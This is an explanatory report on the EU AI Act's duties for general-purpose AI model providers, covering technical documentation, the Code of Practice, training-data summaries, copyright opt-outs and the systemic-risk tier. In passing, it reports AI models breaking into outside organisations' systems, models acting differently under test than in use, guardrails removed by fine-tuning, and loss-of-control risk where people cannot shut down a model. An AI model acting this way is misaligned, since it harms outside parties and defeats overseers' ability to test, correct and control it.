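The Commission has said it may take benchmarks into account in future. Capability tests would deal better with a small but versatile model, or a large but narrow one. But they could easily miss the removal of safeguards, because a model that no longer refuses dangerous requests may score the same on reasoning and comprehension as before.

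Detecting that kind of change requires testing the modified model's behavior again after each round of training. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), which studies fine-tuned models that developers retrain, warns that results for one version do not describe the next. It also finds that a full audit takes only minutes to hours of compute for training recipes like those it examined, so access to the model is a bigger obstacle than compute.

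## Documentation for regulators and for companies that build on a model

A provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and a separate set of information for companies that build products on the model. The two overlap, but the provider can withhold much of the technical documentation from those companies. It does not have to publish either one.

Article 53(1)(a) requires documentation for regulators, and Article 53(1)(b) requires documentation for companies that build on the model. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents of each. The Digital Omnibus changed neither duty, according to the European Commission's consolidated text.

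The provider gives regulators their file only when the AI Office asks for it, and a national authority that needs part of it requests it through the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must supply the file for downstream companies without waiting for a request. The Act extends this duty to companies that "intend to integrate" the model, so a start-up still comparing models should be able to get the file before it chooses one.

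### What each file contains

The table compares the minimum documentation for the authorities, listed in *Annex XI*, with the minimum for downstream providers, listed on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page.

| Item | Authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model is meant to perform, and the kinds of AI system it can go into | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes |
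| Release date and methods of distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, with their maximum size |
| Instructions, infrastructure and tools for integration | Yes | Yes |
| Interaction with outside hardware and software; software versions | No | Yes |
| Type and origin of the data, and how the provider cleaned and filtered it | Yes | Yes |
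| Amount of data, its main characteristics, and how the provider obtained and selected it | Yes | No |
| Methods for detecting unsuitable data sources and identifiable biases | Yes | No |
| Main design choices, the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimise for | Yes | No |
| Training compute and training time | Yes | No |
| Energy consumption | Yes | No |
| Evaluation methods and results, adversarial testing, and how the software components fit together | Models with systemic risk | No |

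The last row is narrower than the Act, because Article 53(1)(a) requires every provider to document its testing process and evaluation results, whether or not the model has systemic risk. The annex sets only a minimum, and it applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so the documentation for a small, low-risk model can be less detailed than that for a large or risky one.

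Most of the information that only the authorities see concerns how the provider made the model. The compute figure, for instance, helps the AI Office check whether a model has crossed the threshold for systemic risk. A provider that does not know its model's energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used. The Commission can set common methods for measuring compute and energy. Without them, providers may calculate energy consumption differently, making their figures hard to compare.

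The description of how the provider looked for bias is the most awkward item to keep from customers. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that turns a model into a credit-scoring system will have to examine its own data for bias. The documentation it gets from the model provider must cover the type, origin and curation of the model's training data, but not the provider's checks for bias in that data. A national authority inspecting the credit-scoring system can obtain a description of those checks through the AI Office if it strictly needs it, so the authority could know more about the model than the company does.

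Even the authorities may learn little from this item, because the provider has to describe its methods for detecting bias "where applicable", and a provider that used none can state that.

### Two tests for the downstream file

Under Article 53(1)(b), the documentation for companies that build on a model must cover the items in Annex XII. It must also give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to comply with their own obligations under the Act. These further requirements matter because the annex has no item for limitations or test results, so a provider can cover every item and still not comply.

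The maker of the furniture shop's assistant would want to know how often the model invents a delivery date when an order record is missing, which languages it handles badly, and what happens when a customer pastes in a very long email chain. Annex XII covers only the last of these, by requiring the model provider to state the maximum input size. The first test is the legal basis for expecting the other two.

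The second test depends on what the recipient is building. The assistant's maker needs almost nothing from the model provider to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. If the maker adapts the assistant to judge loan applicants, it will have to manage risks, test the system and design it for human oversight, which requires knowing far more about the model. The provider writes one file for both products and may not know that either exists. It can reasonably write for common uses and answer questions about unusual ones, but that may not give the maker of a hiring tool, for example, enough information.

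Recital 101 refers to downstream providers' obligations "under this or other regulations", but Article 53, which sets out the duty, mentions only obligations under the AI Act. A company that needs information about a model to comply with data protection law can cite the recital in support of its request, but the article gives it no clear right to an answer.

### The limit set by trade secrets

The duty to provide documentation to companies that build on a model applies "without prejudice to the need to observe and protect" intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. The duty towards the authorities has no such reservation, so the provider has to give them its secrets, which they must keep confidential under Article 78.

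The reservation applies to both tests and to the Annex XII list, and the Act does not settle whether confidentiality or disclosure prevails when they conflict. The exact mix of a model's training data is an easy case for confidentiality, because it is valuable to rivals and a downstream provider can usually build a product without it. A model's poor performance in Finnish is much harder to describe as a trade secret, and a file that left it out would fail the first test.

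Requests for information are difficult to handle when a useful answer would also reveal part of how the provider made its model. For example, a company that makes a credit-scoring system might ask how the provider filtered text about ethnic groups and which errors remained. A full answer could help a competitor copy the filtering, but a refusal could leave the company unable to explain a pattern in its own system's decisions.

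A provider can often disclose a result without the method, for instance by reporting the errors that remain after filtering but not how the filter works. That seems the best reading of the reservation for confidential information, because a provider that could withhold any inconvenient fact as confidential would have hardly any duty left. It can also share details under a confidentiality agreement, though it may be reluctant to do so with a company that also competes with it. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* cautiously describes providers as "seemingly allowed" to protect their secrets when they answer requests under the Code of Practice.

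### The Transparency chapter of the Code

The Code of Practice combines the two lists in one form. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) sets out three measures for companies that sign: document the model, provide the information to those entitled to it, and control the information's quality. Under the Code, signing is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

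Signatories must have all the information in the Model Documentation Form ready when they put a model on the market, but they may record it in another format. Crosses beside each field show whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. For several items, the level of detail also depends on the recipient.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
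|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Not included |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
| Training time | Days elapsed and total chip-days | A range | Not included |
| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Not included |
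| Measures to detect bias | Description | Description | Not included |
| Origin of the data | Tick boxes | Tick boxes | Tick boxes |
| Hardware, software and other means for integration | Not included | Not included | Description |

For a model with 70 billion parameters, the AI Office would get that number, while everyone else would learn only that the model has between 50 and 100 billion. Annex XII lists "number of parameters", so the range is the Code's interpretation of the law. Companies that fine-tune a model need its number of parameters and training tokens to estimate the original training compute, but the form gives them only a range for the parameters and nothing for the tokens. Unless the provider publishes more or answers a request, they may have to use the much lower fallback threshold.

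The form is also brief, with recommended lengths of 20 words for the architecture, 400 for the training process and 200 for detecting bias. Providers tick boxes such as "web crawling" or "user data" to show where the data came from. Intended uses are hard to document for a model with no fixed purpose. A provider may describe either the uses it intends or the ones it restricts, so it can complete that field without saying what the model is for.

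The form has no field for evaluation results or known limitations. Signatories with systemic-risk models document their evaluations under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, but other providers could complete every field and still lack the results that Article 53(1)(a) requires. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* finds "significant omissions and misstatements" in the Code and warns that some of these could create a compliance risk for companies that rely on it. A provider that used the completed form as its only documentation would take such a risk.

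The Code partly fills the gap for downstream providers by letting them request more information. Signatories must publish contact details for these requests and answer within a reasonable time, no later than 14 days after receiving a request "save for exceptional circumstances". The information must be necessary for understanding the model in the product concerned and for complying with the Act, and the reservation for trade secrets also applies. A company also has to know what to ask. If the provider has found that its model handles dates badly but hasn't mentioned it, a customer may only discover the problem when its own users complain.

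The AI Office sets the deadline in each request. It must state the request's legal basis and purpose, and may ask only for the items in the form that are strictly necessary for the task.

When the facts about a model change, signatories update the documentation and keep the earlier versions until ten years after the model went on the market. A signatory that released a model in the EU in October 2025 would have to keep every earlier version until October 2035, including one it replaced in 2034. This lets an investigator see what the provider had recorded at the time of an incident. The retention period and the 14-day limit come from the Code, not from Article 53.

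Signatories to the Code commit to checking their documentation for quality and integrity, retaining it as evidence of compliance, and protecting it against unintended changes. The Code encourages them to follow established protocols and technical standards but does not name any, and it does not require an outside audit of the documentation.

The Code of Practice also encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the documentation. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* criticises the lack of a requirement to publish and proposes public transparency reporting.

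### What companies publish

Because the files are private, outsiders can only examine what companies choose to publish. The broadest survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth a point each. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use after release. Bommasani, vice-chair of the working group behind the Transparency chapter, also co-wrote the index.

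The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on themselves. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, the researchers collected public information with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised scores by about ten points on average.

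The average final score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14. The seven companies in the middle, among them Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged 36. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, although a business that sells a less expensive model to other companies may have less to lose from disclosure.

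Companies were least open about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models and 26% for computing resources. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute for their final training run. The developers whose models probably used the most compute were the least open about it.

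Much of this missing information belongs in the documentation for authorities, so a company can keep it from the public without breaching Article 53. The findings on basic facts are more relevant to customers. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model, a category that includes its size and architecture. Annex XII requires providers to disclose size and architecture to downstream providers, so the documentation they receive should contain facts that these companies had not published.

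The index does not show whether any of the companies broke the law. It assessed their main models as of May 2025, three months before the duties began, and providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Companies that signed the Code scored slightly higher than the others, but the Code is unlikely to be the reason, since most of the information-gathering took place before it came out.

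The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before falling in 2025. It fell partly because the test got harder, with 55 of the 100 indicators new in 2025 and only nine unchanged. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that submitted their own reports also dropped, from 74% to 30%. Four companies new to the index scored between 14 and 32, and without them the average would have been about 49.

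However, some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest. Of the nine companies in both editions, only IBM and Writer improved. The other seven scored lower, including Mistral, which lost 37 points, and Meta, which lost 29.

Companies were much more willing to publish test results. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only two provided the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model may do well on a test because it has already seen the answers. Including such results in legally required documentation would not make them more reliable.

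### Model cards on Hugging Face

The index covers large companies. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, is a useful source on everyone else. Each upload there has a "card" that describes it. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched about 4.2 million cards describing models, datasets and applications that existed by 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers.

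A search for the Act's name, number and abbreviation matched 2,000 cards, which two people then checked. Many were false hits, partly because "aia" is also the code for the Arosi language. Only 1,394 cards mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000 of those searched.

Of the 1,012 model cards among them, 955 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a paragraph. Some owners said they complied, and others said users in the EU were responsible for complying. Few explained how anyone had complied. One owner argued that the Act's threshold of 10²³ FLOP put a model outside the rules, but that figure is only an indicative criterion in the Commission's guidelines. In a discussion thread, the owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 gave the coming requirements as one reason for retiring the models.

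The figure of one in 3,000 does not measure compliance, because many uploads are not general-purpose AI models, and many owners of those that are may qualify for the open-source exemption. A card could also contain all the information listed in Annex XII without naming the Act, and the researchers left out cards not in English.

But a third of the model repositories had no card, so some owners may not have published the information that the exemption requires. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that Hugging Face could automatically check whether a repository needs documentation and offer its owner a template. That would probably help small providers more than further legal guidance, since they would see the template when they upload a model.

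### Why a system card is not the legal file

Developers often release a new model with a model card or system card, which reports on the model's abilities and safety tests. A provider can reuse this material in the two files Article 53 requires, because the article prescribes what they must contain but not their format. The card alone is unlikely to be enough, since Wan and colleagues found that cards and technical reports generally lacked essential information about the model itself.

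A developer decides what goes into a system card and whether to revise it, but the AI Act sets minimum contents for the documentation it requires and obliges the provider to keep it current. A system card may also describe a chatbot with its filters on. A downstream provider that buys access to the model alone may not get those filters, so the card's safety results may not apply to its product.

In other respects, a good model card is more informative than the completed Model Documentation Form. It may report failures and test results that the form has no field for, and anyone can read it. A company choosing a model should therefore get both, and ask the provider about anything missing from both.

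The AI Office can request more information if it finds a provider's published material insufficient. In October 2026, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient (cited in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The requests followed incidents in which the companies' models had broken into outside organisations' systems, and covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

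## Disclosure to the public: training content, copyright and AI-generated output

Article 53 requires every model provider, including providers of open-source models, to publish a summary of the content used to train the model. This is the only document the article requires them to publish. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but they can keep the policy private. Article 50 requires companies that supply generative AI systems to mark the output as artificial.

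### The template, field by field

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the mandatory form for the summary. The summary covers data from every stage of training, whether or not anyone holds rights in it. Documents that a model only looks up while answering a question don't count, unless the model learns from them.

The first part identifies the provider, the model, any earlier model it modifies and the date it went on the EU market. The provider then ticks one of three size ranges for each kind of data. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so the middle range spans a factor of 10,000. The provider also describes the types of content and the languages, and gives the date it last collected data.

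The second part covers sources, and the level of detail depends on where the data came from.

| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which kinds of data |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
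| Web pages collected by or for the provider | Names, purposes and behaviour of the crawlers; dates; types of site; a list of the top domains |
| User data | Whether it trained on data from users of its models or other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | Names of the general-purpose models that generated it, if they are on the market; information about any others |
| Anything else, such as scanned books | A description |

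A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for a given type of content, such as text or images.

Under the template, a provider must list the top 10% of the domains it crawled (visited and copied using an automated program), ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If each had crawled a million domains, a large company would list 100,000 and a small one would list 1,000. The entries are domain names such as example.com, not individual pages.

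In the third part, the provider describes how it respected copyright opt-outs and kept illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, out of the training data.

The provider must publish the training content summary on its website, and wherever else it distributes the model, by the time the model goes on the EU market. If the provider trains the model further on data that would change the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For models already on the market before August 2025, providers may leave gaps where information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, but they must state and justify those gaps.

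### What a reader can learn from a summary

Suppose a cookery writer with a recipe blog wants to know whether a company trained its model on her work. She can look for her domain in the summary's list, but it will appear only if the company took a lot of text from it compared with other sites. Even then, she will not learn which recipes the company used. If her publisher licensed her cookbook to the company, the summary will show only that the company has licences for text.

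The domain list also has a gap, because it covers only pages that the provider collected itself or had someone collect for it. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many AI companies use, counts as a public dataset, so a provider that took the blog from it has to name the archive but not the websites in it. The writer could search the archive herself if she knew which version the provider used, but in August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most providers named Common Crawl without giving the version.

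The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used content from a domain outside the list. The AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but does not investigate whether a particular work was in the training data. A rights holder who wants to establish that would need to go to mediation or court.

Chatbot users can learn from a training data summary whether the company trains on their conversations, and a downstream provider can see which languages the data covers. But the summary won't include the company's reasons for choosing its data. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a list of contents is of little use for accountability without those reasons. For example, the public does not know how the large companies' crawlers decide which pages to collect first,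 a choice that can favour older, well-linked sites in English.

### Three published summaries

Published summaries vary greatly in detail. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Apertus 1.5 family of open models, is one of the more detailed. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) are much less detailed.

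| | Apertus 1.5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 17 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion | More than 10 trillion |
| Large public datasets named | 18, with links and licences | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| Licensed data | None | Yes, text and images | Neither "yes" nor "no"; describes "partnerships" |
| Crawlers | Used, but no details | ClaudeBot | GPTBot |
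| Domains crawled | Blank | Types of site | Types of site |
| User data | None | Feedback, and chats and coding sessions of users who allow it | Data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs |
| Models that generated synthetic data | Blank | Types of model, no names | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed models |

Outsiders can download and inspect the datasets named in the Apertus summary. The institute has also published much of the code it used to prepare them. But it ticked "yes" for crawlers without giving any of the information about them that the template requires.

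Anthropic and OpenAI do disclose some useful facts about their training data. Anthropic reports that some of its data came from physical texts it acquired, and that it may train on its employees' use of internal models. OpenAI reports that it hired experienced professionals to create examples of office work.

Neither company lists the domains it crawled. Both describe categories, such as document-sharing sites, and Anthropic adds that these include sites ending in .com, .org and .net. The template calls for domain names and suggests a downloadable file, so categories alone can hardly be enough, although the Commission's notice gives the companies a slight excuse by describing the list as in "summarised narrative form".

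### How many providers have published one

Most large providers published nothing for much of the first year. In 2026, before enforcement began, the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reported that only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models. Many more summaries appeared just before the Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), for instance, is marked as the first version and dated 30 July.

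The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, keeps the main count of published training-content summaries. On 7 August it had found 39 and thought 20 were missing. By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, as well as 46 models that seemed to need one but for which the researchers could find none. The 46 included GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. The list is preliminary, and some of these models may share another model's summary. Some summaries are also hard to find. OpenAI, for example, put its on a general help page rather than with its model documentation.

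The lab found no summary of training content, which the Act requires, for any of the four IBM models or two Writer models it listed. This is surprising because both companies had disclosed training details that other companies withheld in the 2025 transparency index.

The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) defines transparency as giving information clearly, accurately and consistently, and usefulness as whether people can understand the training from the summary and act on it. Of the 64 summaries graded by December, seven received an A+ for usefulness, all from smaller organisations such as Pleias, Bria AI and the Swiss institute. Every OpenAI and Anthropic summary received a D+ for usefulness, and Google's two received a C.

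Small omissions can affect these grades a lot. In August, the AI Accountability Lab scored Apertus 1.5 at 54% for transparency (*Apertus v1.5*, 2026), slightly below its 56% for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). Apertus got full marks for its public datasets but almost none for the section on crawling. Its grades have since risen to B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness.

The lab's findings on individual fields are more informative than the grades. As of 7 August, no provider had named the websites it crawled, and some, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers. A site owner needs a crawler's name to block it. The lab also criticised phrases such as "may use", which leave open whether a company filtered its data.

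### The copyright policy and the right to opt out

Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a copyright policy that covers, in particular, how they identify and respect opt-outs from text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material).

Training involves copying, and copying normally needs the rights holder's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining if the person copying has lawful access to the work and the rights holder has not opted out by expressly reserving the right. If they have, the provider needs a licence. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) notes that the EU's Court of Justice had yet to rule in case C-250/25 on how to interpret the exception.

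An opt-out for online material can be machine-readable. The usual method is robots.txt, a file that a website's owner uses to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. The cookery writer can use it to block GPTBot and ClaudeBot from her blog. But robots.txt covers only the website it is on, so if a newspaper reprints one of her recipes, only the newspaper can block crawlers from that page.

Adding a robots.txt file does not remove copies that a crawler has already made. The Swiss institute therefore checked which sites had blocked common AI crawlers by January 2025 and deleted those sites' pages from its web data back to 2013. Anthropic states only that ClaudeBot follows robots.txt "where appropriate" in its summary.

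In December 2025, the Commission consulted on which other opt-out protocols providers should recognise (SCL, 2025). In its 2026 reply to Parliament, it said it was still working towards an agreed list and finishing a study of a central register that would recognise works by their digital fingerprints. With such a register, an opt-out could still apply when a recipe or photograph is copied from one website to another.

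### What signatories to the Copyright chapter promise

The Code of Practice has a chapter on the copyright policy. Companies that sign it commit to write the policy down in one document and make particular staff responsible for it. The Code encourages them to publish a summary of the policy but does not require it. The other commitments are more specific:

- **Crawling:** They will not bypass paywalls or other technical barriers. They will exclude websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial-scale infringers.
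- **Opt-outs:** Their crawlers will follow robots.txt, and they will comply with other widely adopted machine-readable methods. They will publish information about their crawlers and let rights holders sign up for notice of changes.
- **Output:** They will take proportionate technical steps to stop their models from reproducing protected training content unlawfully. Their terms of use will prohibit infringing uses, or, for an open-source model, the documentation will warn against them.
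- **Complaints:** They will name a contact for rights holders and handle complaints fairly and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered.

The commitment on output applies whether the provider uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another company. That makes sense, because a downstream provider cannot easily tell when a model's output reproduces its training data. One possible safeguard is to change how the model is trained. For Apertus, the Swiss institute excluded about one token in 50 from the text the model learned to predict, which makes it hard for the model to memorise long passages.

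The crawling and opt-out commitments have the same gap as the domain list because they cover only crawlers that signatories use or have others use for them. Copyright law still applies to existing datasets from third parties, but the Code has no specific commitment to check them. The complaints procedure also has no fixed deadline for responding to the cookery writer, whereas providers have 14 days to answer downstream providers' requests.

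Following the chapter does not settle whether a provider has complied with copyright law itself, which national courts and the Court of Justice decide.

### Traceable works or trade secrets?

Rights holders want to trace individual works because an opt-out is hard to enforce if they cannot tell whether a company ignored it. They also need to know who used their work before they can ask for payment. Major copyright holders complained that the Code's third draft offered "no meaningful assistance" to people trying to enforce their rights (Fortune, 2025). The think tank Bruegel (2025) argued instead that the same draft unnecessarily restricted access to training material.

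Providers object to detailed disclosure mainly because rivals could copy their choice and mixture of data without paying for the experiments behind them. These choices affect how good a model is. xAI has made this argument in a US court, claiming that California's law on training-data disclosure forces it to reveal trade secrets. A federal court rejected its challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing, according to Orr. Providers also object to the cost, since they would have to work out who owns the rights in billions of pages, many of which do not name an author.

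Providers probably have reasons besides trade secrets for keeping their training content summaries vague. Orr points out that copyright lawsuits also encourage secrecy, since a detailed list of sources could help the people suing. Outsiders cannot tell from a vague summary which reason the provider had.

Recital 107 sets the principle that the summary of training content must be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". It suggests listing the main data collections and describing the other sources. The Commission concluded that a list of individual works would go beyond a summary, and that providers need not disclose the exact mix of their data. It required the least detail about licensed data because the rights holders are already parties to the contracts.

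Open Future, the civil society group that published *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, had proposed that providers disclose exact figures for the size and composition of their datasets. The AI Office adopted the group's categories of data sources but chose broad ranges instead of exact figures.

In principle, this is a reasonable compromise, because providers keep their training recipes secret while rights holders get a list of the most heavily used websites. But without the domain lists, rights holders have received little of what the template was meant to give them. Enforcing the domain-list requirement would help them more than redesigning the template. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the AI Office's first information requests, in August 2026, covered copyright.

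However, enforcement would not make individual works traceable. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution calling the existing framework insufficient. The Commission replied that it would consider further ways to help rights holders get the information they need for licensing and enforcement.

### Marking AI-generated output

Article 50 applies to AI systems, not models. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect that it is artificial. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it or has editorial control over it.

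A company that only supplies a model has no duty to mark AI-generated output, but most large model providers also sell products. OpenAI has this duty for ChatGPT because ChatGPT is an AI system. It attaches Content Credentials, which record a file's origin, and embeds hidden signals called SynthID watermarks in images and audio.

If the maker of the furniture shop's assistant added a feature that generated pictures of a sofa in the customer's living room, the maker would have to mark them as AI-generated, even if another company's model produced them. The maker could comply more easily if the model provider had already built in a watermark.

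A separate voluntary code gives practical steps for both duties, with one section for providers and another for deployers. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, and the Commission published the final version in June 2026, according to the Maltese data protection authority (IDPC, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

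The marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems on the market before then had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The extra time covered only machine-readable marking, so deployers have had to label deepfakes since August, even when they use an older system.

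## Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 gives providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models four duties on top of those in Article 53. It lists no specific risks or deadlines. Most of the practical detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it.

### How a model enters this tier

Under Article 51, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 51* page mentions technical tools for judging capabilities, but in practice the test is training compute. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 24 trillion tokens would just exceed that figure.

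The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the two weeks can start before training has finished.

With its notification, a provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that advanced capabilities alone should not be enough for the classification, since a model with near-perfect guardrails might pose no systemic risk. Article 52 gives this reading some support, because it lets the provider show that the model does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". The Commission's guidelines seem narrower. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider has to base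 its argument on the model's capabilities, so pointing only to safety filters would probably fail. That seems right for downloadable models, since a little fine-tuning can remove their guardrails. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria for designation include the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, according to the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. A very widely used model could therefore qualify because of its impact. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

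Designation may not work well for specialised models. ESM3, a protein model, falls below the compute threshold, but models of its kind could make biological weapons easier to develop. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that it falls into a "blind spot" created by ambiguities in the Act and the Commission's narrow guidelines. Unless ESM3 is classified as a model with systemic risk, the AI Office cannot use Article 55 to require its developer to restrict access.

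The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. In a July 2025 statement, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be in the tier. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the statement alongside the chapter.

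The chairs also warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, but the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. The chairs asked the Commission to update the figure, consider tests based on capabilities, and make the presumption quicker to contest. The figure was still 10²⁵ in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of 30 July 2026.

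### The four duties

**Evaluation.** The provider must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing. A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, which would limit how far the results can be trusted.

**Risk assessment and mitigation.** The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks from developing, selling or using the model. Including development fits awkwardly with Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. One possible reading is that a provider must have dealt with the risks that arose during development by the time it releases the model. The Code avoids the problem for signatories, who agree to assess risks throughout the model's life.

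**Incident reporting.** The provider must track and document serious incidents, and report them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must also inform national authorities where appropriate. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one in which an AI *system* directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
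- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

**Cybersecurity.** The provider must protect the model and its physical infrastructure. A thief who copies the parameters can run the model without the provider's monitoring, and the provider cannot get the copy back.

A provider can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with all four duties, or show the Commission that it complies in another way. Signing the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, although some commentators write that it does. Only a harmonised standard can create that presumption, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that no such standard yet exists for general-purpose AI models.

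### One model under the Code

Suppose the company that supplies the model for the furniture shop's assistant has signed the Code and plans a much larger successor. The new model will have 400 billion parameters and train on 30 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or seven times the threshold. The company finalizes the plan on 1 March, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March.

**Framework.** The Code requires the company to approve a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk, within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release. If the company notifies on 15 March, it has until 12 April at the latest. The framework sets out when the company will test the model during training, what level of risk it will accept, and which safeguards it will need as capabilities grow. It also gives the company's estimate of when it will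 build a model more dangerous than any it has now. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests advanced models, has published an example for a hypothetical developer, drawn mainly from the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

During training, the company runs lighter tests at points it set in the framework, such as after using a certain amount of compute. It does the full assessment before release.

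**Identifying risks.** Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe this step as having two tracks. On one, the company must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** The model makes attacks or accidents easier or more damaging, for example by helping someone without much training to design or obtain a weapon.
- **Loss of control:** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
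- **Cyber offence:** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws and writing the code to exploit them.
- **Harmful manipulation:** The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion or deception.

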